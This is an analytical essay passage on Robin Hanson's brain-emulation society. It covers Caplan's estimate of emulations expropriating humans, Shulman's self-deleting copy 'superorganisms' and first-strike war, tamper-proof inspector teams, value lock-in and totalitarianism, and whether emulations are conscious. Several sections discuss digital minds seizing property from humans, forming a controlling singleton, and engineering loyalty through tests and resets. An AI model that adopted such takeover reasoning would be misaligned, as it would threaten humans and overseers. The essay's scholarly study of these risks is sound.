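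Hanson argues this more fully in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (Overcoming Bias). Almost any small group would lose everything if everyone else agreed to turn on it. But reaching such an agreement takes a lot of effort, so the victims would have to own enough to make it worthwhile. After turning on one group, people would find it easier to turn on another, and everyone who took part would have to worry about being next. A well-connected group would also hear of the plan early and could retaliate or suggest a different victim.

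The post quotes his 1994 essay on uploads, in which he asks why short people don't rise up and kill tall people. Part of his answer is that they have tall friends. He thought violence was more common between groups that live apart or belong to sharply separate classes, so he advised letting uploads live, work, borrow and trade among ordinary people.

By that standard, the society in his later book looks dangerous. Its ems live in a few dense cities, apart from the humans. If a human took an hour to answer a message, a kilo-em would wait six subjective weeks for the reply, and few friendships would survive that. Ems might also have less reason than the short people in the essay to fear being the next target, because bodies and computers differ so clearly that ems could easily agree to stop at biological humans.

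Shared law might still protect people who had no em friends. Hanson's *Prefer Law To Values*, on Overcoming Bias, compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree doesn't need to share the residents' values as long as the residents respect property. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a LessWrong post about his view, starts from the worry that powerful machines would take human property whenever they would gain more than they lost by stealing it, though its author had moved somewhat toward Hanson's view. Retired humans would produce almost nothing that ems wanted, so their safety would depend on ems having more to lose than to gain by stealing from them.

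Scientific American considers Hanson too optimistic. It argues that very intelligent uploads should find a way to take all of the humans' income, and that humans would then die out unless the uploads supported them. Suppose that keeping every human alive took a tenth of the world's output at the start. After a year in which the economy doubled every month, it would take only about one part in 41,000. But humans would be living on charity and could not force the uploads to provide it.

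### Caplan's calculation

Caplan objects that ems live through millennia in one human year, so a promise that lasts for many em generations may not last long in human time. He estimates that even a 0.5 per cent chance of each em generation expropriating humanity would add up to a chance of around 40 per cent per human year. The expropriation would probably happen within the lifetimes of the humans who welcomed the first ems.

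To check his figure, let p be the chance that any one generation takes the humans' property. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − p. Humans keep their property through n generations only if every one of them leaves it alone, and if the generations are independent, the chance of that is (1 − p)^n. The chance that humans lose their property at some point is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.5 per cent and n is 100 generations, (1 − p)^n is 0.606, so P is about 39 per cent. Caplan doesn't say how long a generation lasts. A calendar year would contain 100 generations if each lasted ten subjective years and ems ran at 1,000 times human speed (kilo-ems), or if each lasted 25 subjective years and ems ran at 2,500 times human speed. Other assumptions for kilo-ems give very different answers.

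| Risk per generation | Subjective length of a generation | Risk in one calendar year | Risk in two calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 years | 39% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 25 years | 18% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 100 years | 5% | 10% |
| 0.05% | 10 years | 5% | 10% |

A generation of ems is hard to define, since most of them start work as copies of trained adults. A century would be a reasonable choice, because Hanson has given that as the length of a useful em career, but the risk per subjective year is a clearer measure. A risk of 0.5 per cent per decade is about one in 2,000 per subjective year, and a kilo-em society goes through 1,000 subjective years in each calendar year. Keeping the risk below 1 per cent per calendar year would require a risk below about one in 100,000 per subjective year. If ems ran at only ten times human speed, a calendar year would hold a single ten-year generation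 and the risk would be 0.5 per cent.

Biological humans would want to be safe for much longer than a year. Someone who hoped to live another 40 years beside kilo-ems would live through 4,000 ten-year generations of them. For a 90 per cent chance of keeping their property throughout, the risk per generation would have to be about 0.0026 per cent, roughly 190 times smaller than in Caplan's example. Hanson expects the em era to end long before then, but the humans would still live beside whatever replaced it.

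Caplan's figure is for the expropriation of humans, but the same arithmetic applies to any constant risk, including the risk that ems destroy themselves. Hellman (2012) calculates in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, a handout for a Stanford course, that a 1 per cent annual risk compounds to about 63 per cent over a century. Kilo-ems would live through a century in about five weeks. If their rivalries carried a 1 per cent risk of all-out war per subjective year, such a war would more likely than not break out within the first calendar month.

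### Whether the risk would stay the same

Caplan offers no evidence for his 0.5 per cent. The lifetimes of past states provide a rough comparison. Ciliberti's *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025) found that the 168 empires it studied lasted 298 years on average. Their lifetimes fitted an exponential curve, as they would if the yearly risk of collapse were constant and the same for old and young empires.

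An em government as fragile per subjective year as Ciliberti's empires would have about a 3 per cent chance of lasting one calendar year at kilo-em speed. But property can survive a change of government. William the Conqueror took most of the English nobility's land after 1066, while the revolution of 1688 left most landowners with their land. Caplan's 0.5 per cent per decade implies that humans would keep their property for about 2,000 subjective years on average. This estimate would be about right if em governments fell as often as Ciliberti's empires and humans lost their property in one collapse in seven. Those assumptions don't seem unreasonable, although ancient empires are a weak guide to a society of software.

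Other evidence suggests that states weaken with age. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, analysed hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest that growing inequality, environmental damage, increasing complexity and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense might explain the rise. Kilo-ems would live through two subjective centuries in about ten weeks. If their institutions decayed at the same subjective rate, a stable first month would be poor evidence that the rest of the year would be stable.

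Caplan also expects the risk to rise. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It), he argues that within a few generations ems would develop their own identity and friendships, which could lead to genocide. They would vastly outnumber humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing. But ems wouldn't necessarily forget humans as quickly as people forget their ancestors. A new copy made from an early scan would remember its human parents, however many subjective centuries had passed since the scan. Each generation would also add retired ems, who would share humans' interest in secure property. The risk could therefore fall with time, although slow retirees might have little influence over fast workers.

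Some of the danger would also depend on calendar time. Anyone who wanted to kill biological humans would need weapons, and factories wouldn't make them faster just because the managers thought faster. If the preparations took six calendar months, kilo-ems would have to stick to the plan and keep it secret for 500 subjective years, which is longer than most of Ciliberti's empires lasted. The bottlenecks that Caplan expects to slow the em economy would slow this attack too. Ems could take shares and bonds much more quickly, since these would be records on computers that ems ran. If nine-tenths of Caplan's risk came from acts that needed slow physical work, and therefore grew only with calendar time, his 39 per cent would fall to about 5 per cent.

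### Whether the generations would be independent

The formula assumes that each generation's risk is independent of what earlier generations did. Human generations differ because new people grow up in new circumstances, but an em society could keep copying the same few hundred minds for much the same work. If the leaders of the biggest clans respected human property for one subjective decade, copies of the same people would probably respect it in the next. In the extreme case, where every generation makes the same choice as the one before, the risk for the whole year is only 0.5 per cent.

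Humans could also spread their property among several em cities. Suppose they used five, and each city had an independent 39 per cent chance of seizing the property held there within the year. The humans would have about a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 92 per cent chance of losing something. But the seizures might not be independent, because if one city took the humans' property and suffered nothing for it, the others would have less reason to hold back.

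Uncertainty about p also changes the result. If p is equally likely to be zero or 1 per cent, its average is still 0.5 per cent, but the risk over 100 generations is either zero or 63 per cent, which averages about 32 per cent instead of 39. If p has a one in ten chance of being 5 per cent and is otherwise zero, its average is again 0.5 per cent, but the risk for the year is only about 10 per cent.

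In the example with the even chance, a peaceful first year would make the safe possibility more likely, and the risk for the second year would drop to about 17 per cent. But if p were known to be 0.5 per cent, the second year would be as dangerous as the first. When nobody knows how large a constant risk is, the expected risk falls the longer nothing goes wrong. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, applies this principle to the way people value rewards they have to wait for.

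Hellman argues that an estimate of nuclear risk can be useful even if it is wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, because it can still distinguish a deterrent that would fail once in 100 million years, which would be acceptable, from one with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, which would not. Errors of that size matter a great deal in Caplan's example. With 100 generations in a year, a risk per generation ten times smaller than his gives a yearly risk of about 5 per cent, and one ten times larger gives a yearly risk of more than 99 per cent.

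### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that Caplan had taken him to offer more reassurance than he could. He had called the survival of humans as retirees "a reasonable hope", which he said was very different from telling people not to worry. Even if humans survived the year or two of the em era, he could say little about what would happen to them next.

Caplan reprinted Hanson's answer and told him to forget about guarantees. Caplan said his own argument implied that biological humans would probably be wiped out one year into the em era, and he asked whether it was wrong and, if so, why. Hanson doesn't answer that in his reply. But Caplan had also claimed more than his calculation supported. He had calculated a 40 per cent chance of losing property, which is too low to call probable, and people can lose their property without being killed. At his rate, the chance of expropriation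 would pass 50 per cent only after nearly 17 months.

Hanson could have questioned whether the risk was constant or the generations independent. Either objection might lower the figure a great deal, but the speed of ems would still matter. Laws that had protected pensioners for a few human centuries would have lasted the equivalent of only a few months in an em society, so Hanson needs some reason to think they would last much longer. Caplan himself isn't worried, because he expects ems to be too docile to rob anyone.

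Caplan and Hanson also disagreed about how bad the loss of humanity would be. In Econlib's *On a 0-10 scale, 0 being hell, 10 being paradise* (2016), Caplan asked Hanson to rate several futures. Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans continued without any AI until they died out naturally, 5 to one that reached the em era, and 4.9 to one in which biological humans went extinct a year after that. Caplan was appalled, and wrote in Econlib's *Robin’s answers to my three questions* (2016) that human extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened and that no number of ems could make up for it. Hanson replied that a tenth of a point was a huge harm, because the scale covered the value of the entire future. Peter Gerdes, a reader who thought Hanson's ratings reasonable if ems have experiences, doubted that extinction would be permanent. He thought that anyone who could scan a brain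 could probably assemble a human genome and grow people again, though this would not bring back those who had died without being scanned.

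## Groups of copies that act as one, and the governments they could form

In his calculation, Caplan treats each generation of ems as a new chance for something to go wrong. A group of copies could avoid having generations by deleting its members after a short working life and starting new ones from the same saved file. Shulman calls a group of related ems a superorganism if each member will accept deletion for the sake of the group's aims. In an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), he compared such groups to social insects. He expects competition to favour them, and thinks they would be more willing than ordinary ems to risk a devastating war and better able to form a world government.

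### What a group gains when its members accept deletion

Like the employers of Hanson's spurs, a superorganism could start every short task with a copy loaded from a file saved when the em was at its best, then delete that copy and give its hardware to a fresh one. If a task needed background knowledge, one copy could read the documents first, and the group could save that copy and start others from it. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold for any task that takes less than about an hour.

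The group could also train ems by the trial and deletion that Shulman describes for software changes. It would teach each copy differently and use the best as the template for the next round. Suppose a thousand copies of one em study law by slightly different methods, and their later output varies with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. The best of them should be about 6.5 per cent better than the average, and ten equally successful rounds would nearly double output. But luck on the day of the test would account for part of each winner's lead. If it explained half the variance, each round would add only about 3 per cent, and ten rounds would add a little under 40 per cent.

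Ordinary ems would have little reason to enter a contest that ends with the deletion of 999 of every 1,000 entrants. They could still benefit from the results, since some of the methods would work on anybody. Shulman expects other methods to work only on the em that the group experimented on, and the more of these methods there are, the greater a superorganism's advantage could be.

The group could use the same methods to ensure its members' loyalty. Before copying an em in large numbers, it could put trial copies through psychological tests and staged temptations and examine their software directly. All the copies would start with the motives of the em that passed. Experience might later change those motives, so each copy would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before its values had changed much.

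Such agreement may not be hard to find. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times, as long as another copy could take up her plans and commitments. Depending on their view of personal identity, some ems might see deletion as a small loss of memory. Shulman points out that even a selfish em would have a reason to make its copies care about one another. If it cares equally about two future copies, it does best when neither will harm the other to get ahead.

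### How a small lead could take over the market

When ems earn barely more than they cost to run, a group that is only somewhat more productive can drive the others out. Suppose an hour of ordinary em labour sells for $1.10 and the hardware and power for that hour cost $1. An ordinary em can't pay more than $1.10 for an hour of running time. If the members of a superorganism do 50% more work in the same hour, the group can pay up to $1.65. As it rents more computers, it bids the price up past $1.10, and ems who live on their wages can no longer afford to run. If labour sold for $50 an hour, the price of running time would have to rise fiftyfold to drive ordinary ems out, and they would also have had time to buy their own hardware.

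For this reason Shulman expects superorganisms to become a majority of the population in an unregulated market. His argument applies to ems that depend on wages. An em that owned its hardware could keep running, although it would give up the rent a superorganism would pay for that hardware.

Superorganisms would also find it easier to profit from their own improvements. A company that has spent heavily on training a better em needs to earn the money back, but if the em lets anyone copy it, its wages fall to the cost of running it and customers get most of the benefit. Patents might help, but firms would be very tempted to make illegal copies, because em labour would be a far bigger share of their costs than any software is today. Members of a superorganism would refuse to make more copies than the group wanted, whereas ordinary clans would need contracts and courts to stop their members from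 undercutting one another.

A country could ban superorganisms, but it might need em police whose values didn't drift, and the most reliable police might be a superorganism. The ban could also slow the country's economic growth. If two countries start with equal economies, and one doubles every month while the other doubles every two months, the faster one is 64 times larger after a year. Shulman expects the slower country to give up its ban or come under the other's influence, possibly by force.

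### A war that only one side can afford

Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other, but retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. For a country of individuals who each want to live, that is a disaster, because everyone faces a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism could regard the same losses as no worse than its routine deletions. It would use what it had captured to help build new hardware, then fill that hardware with copies.

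A superorganism reduced to a tenth of its original size would need a little over three doublings to recover. If its economy still doubled every month, that would take about 14 weeks, and it would then have no rival left. Recovery would probably take longer, since the war would have wrecked factories and power stations as well as computers.

Deterrence works by threatening losses that an enemy won't accept. If a superorganism's government can accept losing nine-tenths of its population, its rivals can deter it only by threatening to destroy almost everything it has, including its hidden backups. The rivals would have a reason to build many more weapons, or to strike first.

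Backups make the two kinds of society more alike than the example suggests. An individual em with a copy in a distant vault would face a 90 per cent chance of going into storage until somebody paid to run it again. That is better than death, but the em would have to trust the survivors to pay, whereas a superorganism doesn't mind which of its copies run.

The example also includes only two powers. If there were three of equal size, a superorganism that destroyed one rival would be left with a tenth of its population and face another rival ten times as large, so it might wait or look for an ally instead. The danger seems greatest when two powers dominate the world and one of them doesn't care about its own casualties.

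### Inspectors who forget what they saw

Resetting minds could also help prevent such a war. Shulman considers two states, each governed by copies from its own superorganism. Both want to ban a dangerous technology, but neither would trust the other to comply without inspections, and inspectors with unrestricted access would learn where to aim an attack.

He proposes joint teams with copies from both governments. Each team would run inside a program whose code anyone could read, built to protect the minds in it from tampering. Its members would examine the incoming data together, and each could raise the alarm on its own. All messages would be public and too short to hide a code in. After a period of work, the members would go back to their saved states and remember nothing of what they had seen.

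An inspector could therefore tour every missile base in the rival country and report only that it had found no violation. If it could send only a yes or a no each day, it would need weeks to smuggle out the position of a single base. Some of those answers would be false alarms, which everyone would see. Daily resets would also make it forget which part of the position it had already sent.

Both governments would still have to trust the program. Experts can miss a flaw that somebody has hidden in open code, and the programming contest with the rigged nuclear inspection rewarded entrants for hiding such flaws. The host would also have minds loyal to its rival running on its territory, and might steal a copy of one to practise deceptions on. Shulman doesn't say how to build a program that would prevent this.

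If the method worked, more and more superorganisms could join, and the inspectors could eventually check everyone in the world. The result would be a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making body at the highest level that can prevent any challenge to its authority. It need not be a dictator or a single mind. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper* agreed that even a monopolies commission would count if it could overcome any local challenge.

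Shulman thinks ems would probably try to form a singleton if they could, partly to stop competition that might remove everything worthwhile from their lives. They would have to do it before they spread into space, after which nobody could enforce the rules. Selection might also change their values before they succeeded. He therefore suggests choosing and testing the first ems very carefully, so that any superorganisms descended from them would have decent aims.

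### Hanson's reply

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objects that shared values are hard to maintain and that groups can coordinate without them. He points out that evolution and human history have produced strong loyalty mostly on small scales. The parts of one brain share aims more closely than the members of a family or a species, and a team or firm is more united than a nation. If large groups could easily share values and gained a lot from it, we should expect to see more large groups that do.

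He also doubts that anyone can separate a mind's values from the rest of it. Shulman's argument works best if values are like a small file that every part of the group can read. If they are spread throughout the mind, then parts of the group that adapt to different conditions will come to want different things, and finding and correcting these differences could take a great deal of effort. Even members with identical values might coordinate badly.

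Another problem is that brief copies of one central em learn very little. Copies that spend years designing bridges or negotiating get better at those jobs, but there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned in one mind. The group would have to rely on an em that was good on average, while a rival could use the best em for each job. Hanson adds that evolution has already adapted human minds to loyal teams. Pushing them further in that direction would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

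Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would give ems most of the benefits of superorganisms more easily. Farmers have long used their land well because they knew they would starve if it didn't feed them, and they needed no common purpose to do so. Ems also have the advantage of being able to agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. An em might accept that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to run. Such deals would favour ems who accept them peacefully, but Hanson thinks this requires much less than devotion to a group. Superorganisms would need property rights anyway to stop outsiders from stealing or enslaving their members, and applying those rights among the members too would take little extra effort.

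He concedes that there will be some efficient scale of training, at which every worker doing a certain range of tasks is a copy of the same highly trained em. Those copies will agree more easily, so em organisations may be somewhat larger than ours. But he sees no reason why this should lead to a single organisation that covers the world, and concludes that there is "no coordinate-by-values free lunch".

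Hanson is more convincing about ordinary business. A lawyer who has advised the same client for ten years can't be reset to an earlier saved copy without losing much of what makes her useful. Shulman's method of saving copies after they have learned something would let a superorganism keep a separate file for every kind of specialist. But each specialist would then need its own loyalty tests, because its values could drift during training, and jobs that take longer to learn allow more time for this.

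Shulman's evidence from history is weaker, because no firm or nation has ever been able to copy an adult. The closest natural example may be the body, in which trillions of cells with almost the same genes cooperate and many die for the benefit of the whole. This cooperation can fail, as it does in cancer, but it usually lasts for decades. That supports his claim that copies could cooperate on a huge scale, although cells don't have opinions that change with experience.

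Contracts also need somebody to enforce them. Within a country, courts can do it, so Shulman's superorganisms may offer little that Hanson's clans don't. But Shulman's war and treaty examples involve dealings between countries, where no court can punish a major power. Hanson's reply barely addresses them. He quotes the war example as a case of gains from coordination but doesn't explain how contracts would restrain a government willing to lose nine-tenths of its people.

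The treaty teams may not need superorganisms. An ordinary em might agree, for good pay, to inspect a base and then forget the day, much as Hanson's police spurs would. Its government would have to trust it, but the em wouldn't need to value the state above its own life.

How far Hanson and Shulman differ depends partly on what counts as a somewhat larger organisation. In Hanson's scenario, a clan could have a billion members, most of them spurs that don't see their end as death. If such a clan began to act together politically, it would look a lot like one of Shulman's superorganisms. Hanson gives good reasons to doubt that a clan could stay united while its members learned different things, but a few large clans that stayed united would be enough to cause a war.

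### Minds that merge

Separate copies might combine what they have learned by joining their minds, as Sotala and Valpola (2012) describe in *Coalescing Minds*. The two halves of a human brain communicate through a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. When surgeons cut it, each half seems to have its own attention and knowledge. Sotala and Valpola suggest that, conversely, enough connections between two brains might give each access to the other's memories, or leave only one mind. If both brains were software on the same computer, connecting neurons between them would be much like connecting two neurons within one brain.

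The two brains would have to learn what each other's signals meant. Sotala and Valpola expect this to take at least days, and more likely months or years, for a biological brain joined to an artificial extension. Two kilo-ems that needed a subjective year would finish in about nine hours of clock time. Copies that had separated only recently might find it easier, because their brains would still be nearly the same.

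Merging could help with free riding. In a large group, each member is tempted to do less than its share, because its own effort hardly affects the outcome. Minds that have become one have no separate interests to protect. Even minds with different aims might merge as a kind of alliance, in which the new mind pursues both sets of aims and neither side can betray the other. Sotala and Valpola give the example of one mind that wants to protect Finland's economic interests and another that wants to protect Sweden's. The two countries are close neighbours, so serving both should be fairly easy. Merging with a mind devoted to Uganda's interests would need more thought.

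A group that accepted new members in this way would also be open to sabotage. An enemy could create a mind with false information or slightly wrong aims and send it to join. Even honest minds might be mistaken about how much they agreed. Two communists could merge and then discover that one was a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Merging also exposes every secret either mind holds, including those other people have confided to it.

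Sotala and Valpola think competition might favour ems that don't mind losing their separate identities. Employers could copy the best worker in a field as often as they liked, so an em only 0.1% better than its rivals might replace millions of them. If merged minds had even that small an advantage, ems who refused to merge could soon be rare. But nobody has joined two brains in this way, and their paper deliberately leaves out most of the engineering details.

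If merging worked, it would answer Hanson's objection that a group can't combine what its specialists have learned. But it would also make Shulman's method of keeping values fixed harder to apply, since each merger creates a mind that nobody has tested. Sotala and Valpola warn that the merged mind could have preferences that neither original mind had. A cautious superorganism might therefore copy only particular memories and skills between its members, but nobody knows whether those can be separated from the preferences that go with them.

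### How long a government could stay the same

A government that kept its officials' values fixed for a few years might be able to do so for far longer. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years. They expect AGI to arrive before ems and think newly designed minds would be easier to keep loyal. Copies of a human brain might come into conflict because each would care about its own happiness. Human values also drift more than they need to. But much of the argument applies to ems too, especially if engineers or strict institutions could correct those faults.

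Preserved minds would record values much better than writing does. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a technology invented last year. A government could store the minds of its founders and start one up whenever it had to decide how their principles applied to a new case.

Error correction would protect the files. In the simplest version, a computer keeps several copies of each piece of data and uses the majority value. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of eleven is wrong less than once in two billion times. The computer can then repair the faulty copies and repeat the process. The institution would also store the copies far apart.

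This protects the data from accidents, but it doesn't stop a mind from changing its opinions as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind, explain the situation to each in a different way and let them discuss it. Less experienced officials could supervise those whose work required long experience, and veto anything dangerous. Testers could hold thousands of conversations with copies of the same person, including some under stress or simulated drugs, to learn what would make that person disloyal. They acknowledge that some of these methods would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds.

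If an argument kept changing the officials' minds, the institution could prevent them from ever hearing it. In the extreme, it could stop all progress in philosophy and even technology. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, because a completely stagnant society could achieve it.

To have an even chance of lasting a million calendar years at a constant risk, an institution could fail no more than about once in 1.4 million years on average. Kilo-ems live a thousand subjective years in each calendar year, so their government's risk of failure could be no more than about one in 1.4 billion per subjective year. The yearly risk for Ciliberti's empires was nearly five million times higher.

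Finnveden and colleagues think past governments are a poor guide to how stable a world government would be. Many past governments fell to foreign invasion, the death of leaders, new technology or rebellion. A world government would have no foreign enemies, software minds don't grow old, and soldiers with fixed loyalties don't join a coup. The argument assumes that the institution already has complete military and economic dominance and that its officials are loyal. Finnveden and colleagues are confident that an institution could store its values and defend itself against outsiders, but less sure that it could prevent every kind of drift. They also worry that a single computer attack might do more damage where power is centralised.

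Surveillance of biological humans, at least, would be affordable. In 2022, renting computers with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year to watch one person constantly. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, so ten years later the same surveillance might cost about $300 to $15,000 a year. Ems would be much more expensive to watch relative to the cost of running them. A watcher with the same kind of mind, running at the same speed, uses as much hardware as the em it watches. With one watcher for every resident, half of all the hardware would go to the police.

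The danger in Caplan's calculation gives human leaders an unusual reason to want stability. Finnveden and colleagues think that leaders living alongside much faster minds might have to make society far more stable than usual just to survive for a normal lifetime. A government built to do that would already have much of what it needed to last far longer. It could begin with a few decades of stability and extend them later, without deciding on permanence at the start.

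### When stability is the catastrophe

Caplan thinks a lasting government could be one of the worst possible outcomes. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he says that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed more than 100 million civilians. They needed only a small part of that brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to try to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers. A government that could select and reset ems might get willing servants by copying the most obedient ones, without any terror.

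In extracts from the chapter posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan says the best thing about totalitarian regimes is that the main ones didn't last long. Hitler's fell after less than 13 years because it lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or lucky. He thinks a totalitarian state has to control who comes to power next. But as long as freer countries exist, he argues, the state will fall behind unless its future leaders learn from them, and that contact weakens the leaders' faith in the system. He therefore regards world government as the great political danger, and "anything that helps solve the problem of succession" as the great technological one.

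Ems could remove both sources of weakness. An em ruler wouldn't die of old age, and an earlier copy of himself could succeed him. Officials who were reset every week to the same saved copy would never build up enough doubt to lose faith.

The death of rulers may matter less than Caplan thinks, however. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that dictators would stay in power only about four years longer on average if nobody aged, presumably because most lose power in other ways first. If so, an army and police force of loyal copies would be much more dangerous than an immortal ruler, because they could prevent the coups and revolts that usually end dictatorships.

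Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will appear within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, and he repeated the figure on Econlib (2008). 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* gives a rough estimate of below 1 per cent for stable totalitarianism arising over about the next century. The two estimates are compatible, since Caplan's covers a period ten times as long. Neither is specific to ems, who could experience a thousand years of tyranny in one calendar year.

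Caplan also warns that using world government to prevent other catastrophes could make this one more likely. For example, the copies on Shulman's treaty teams that checked for forbidden weapons could also check for forbidden opinions. Shulman says that an ideologically uniform police force could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people harmed by a world government couldn't escape by moving. Ems would lose a great deal, because an em that controlled its own file could otherwise emigrate by sending the file to another country.

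Herb Kahler, a reader of Caplan's extracts, replied that a world government would also deprive despots of a foreign enemy, their usual excuse for seizing power. He trusted a carefully planned constitution more than an empire that grew up by accident. Another reader, James, answered that governments already ignore constitutional limits and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. Copies that never changed their minds might keep to a constitution more faithfully than human officials have, even if it was a bad one.

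Without a global authority, ems could face Shulman's first strike and the slow loss of values through competition. 80,000 Hours accepts that strong international institutions may be necessary but says it doesn't know how to weigh them against the risk of capture. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an institution resists all changes except those made through a few processes it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Its founders would have to include those exceptions in the first set of files, because officials designed to resist any other change would also resist adding exceptions later.

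## Whether emulated minds would be conscious and count morally

It would be terrible to impose a government that could never change on a trillion people. But if ems have no experiences and no other claim to moral concern, its only victims would be the biological humans living under it. Anyone who thinks ems would be conscious has to see a world of docile em slaves as one of the worst crimes in history, while Caplan can call it a great outcome because he doubts that they would be.

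An em might behave exactly as its original did, it might have experiences, and it might be a moral patient. None of these automatically follows from another. Behaviour is the easiest to check because researchers can give the em and its original the same problems and compare their answers. They can also compare the em's internal activity with recordings from the living brain.

Experience is much harder to check. Philosophers call a being conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to have a headache. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, points out that nobody has a "consciousness meter", and that complete physical knowledge of a brain may leave the question open. He borrows Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision but doesn't know what it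 is like to see red. Engineers could likewise know every line of an em's code and still wonder whether it felt anything.

A moral patient is a being that others may not treat however they please. According to the review *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), philosophers generally accept that consciousness is enough to make something a moral patient, especially if it includes the ability to feel pain. But Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note in a review essay that some philosophers think consciousness isn't necessary for moral status, and some think it is neither necessary nor sufficient. If everything is conscious to some degree, as panpsychists believe, then consciousness can't be sufficient unless electrons have moral status too.

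### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that a faithful em would be conscious comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each state depends on earlier states and outside inputs, regardless of what the parts are made of. Chalmers claims that any system organised like a conscious brain, in enough detail to fix everything it would do, has the same experiences as that brain.

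His argument has five premises:

1. A device could take over the work of one neuron, responding to every input as the neuron would have done.
2. If engineers replace all of a person's neurons with such devices, one at a time, the person's behaviour and judgements stay the same throughout.
3. If the finished machine has no experiences, they must have vanished at a single step or faded over many.
4. It is very unlikely that a rich experience could vanish when engineers replaced one neuron.
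5. It is very unlikely that experience could fade away while a rational person failed to notice.

He concludes that the finished machine is almost certainly conscious.

The devices Chalmers describes are silicon chips that detect the electrical and chemical signals reaching a neuron and send out the right signals in response. He accepts that such chips might never be practical, but he knows of no law of nature that forbids them. If neurons did something that no computer could calculate, the chips would fail. This would not refute his general claim, which covers only systems that have the brain's organisation, but there would be no ems for it to apply to.

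Sudden disappearance would be very strange. Suppose experience vanished when the engineers replaced the forty-billionth neuron. They could then switch the person's whole experience on and off by putting the neuron back and taking it out. If they instead replaced the neuron a few molecules at a time, changing just a few molecules would at some point end the person's inner life. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law contains such a jump.

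Chalmers argues against fading by describing a man called Joe, who has chips in place of about half his neurons and is watching a basketball game. If experience fades, Joe might see tepid pink instead of bright red, hear a distant rumble instead of the crowd's roar, and feel a mild twinge instead of a throbbing headache. Yet Joe praises the vivid uniforms and complains about his head, and he believes what he says, because the chips pass on the same signals as his neurons did. He would be completely wrong about his own experiences even though his reasoning worked perfectly. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that Joe still sees bright red.

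The philosopher John Searle described another possibility, in which you realise with horror that you are going blind as the chips go in. You want to cry out, but you hear your own voice calmly reporting a red object. Your beliefs would be true, but they could no longer affect what you did. Chalmers answers that there is nowhere for these new beliefs to exist, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and Searle wouldn't want to say that the chips were producing them.

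### How good is Joe's judgement?

Some real people are badly wrong about their own experience, such as patients with blindness denial, who insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients have damaged reasoning, whereas Joe's works as well as anyone's. The philosopher Ned Block objects that Joe's ability to observe his own experience has plainly failed, so Joe isn't healthy. Calling him healthy because his organisation is unchanged assumes that organisation is all that matters, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

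A sceptic who distrusts an em's claim to be conscious can also ask why Joe's reports deserve more trust than the em's, since the same pattern of signals produces both. Joe has some living neurons left, but by hypothesis they make no difference to what he says.

Chalmers uses a second thought experiment to argue that the machine's experiences would be of the same kind as the original's. Suppose the all-silicon version of you saw blue where you see red. Ten equal steps of replacement lead from you to it, and at least one of them must change the colour noticeably. Engineers could install the chips for that tenth of your brain as a backup circuit and give you a switch. Each time you flipped it, the apple on your desk would switch between looking red and looking blue, but you would notice nothing, because the rest of your brain would receive the same signals either way. Chalmers considers this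 absurd. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real change if the signals reaching the front of the brain are exactly the same.

The most careful reply to the argument, in Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), doesn't require Joe to be wrong about anything. Mogensen supposes that having a certain experience is having a certain large-scale pattern of brain activity, much as being water is being H2O. A clear, drinkable liquid made of something else wouldn't be water. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Halfway along, there is no fact about whether Joe has his original vivid experience, and he definitely has no dimmer one. His experience therefore doesn't fade in Chalmers's sense, and there is no single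 neuron whose replacement ends it.

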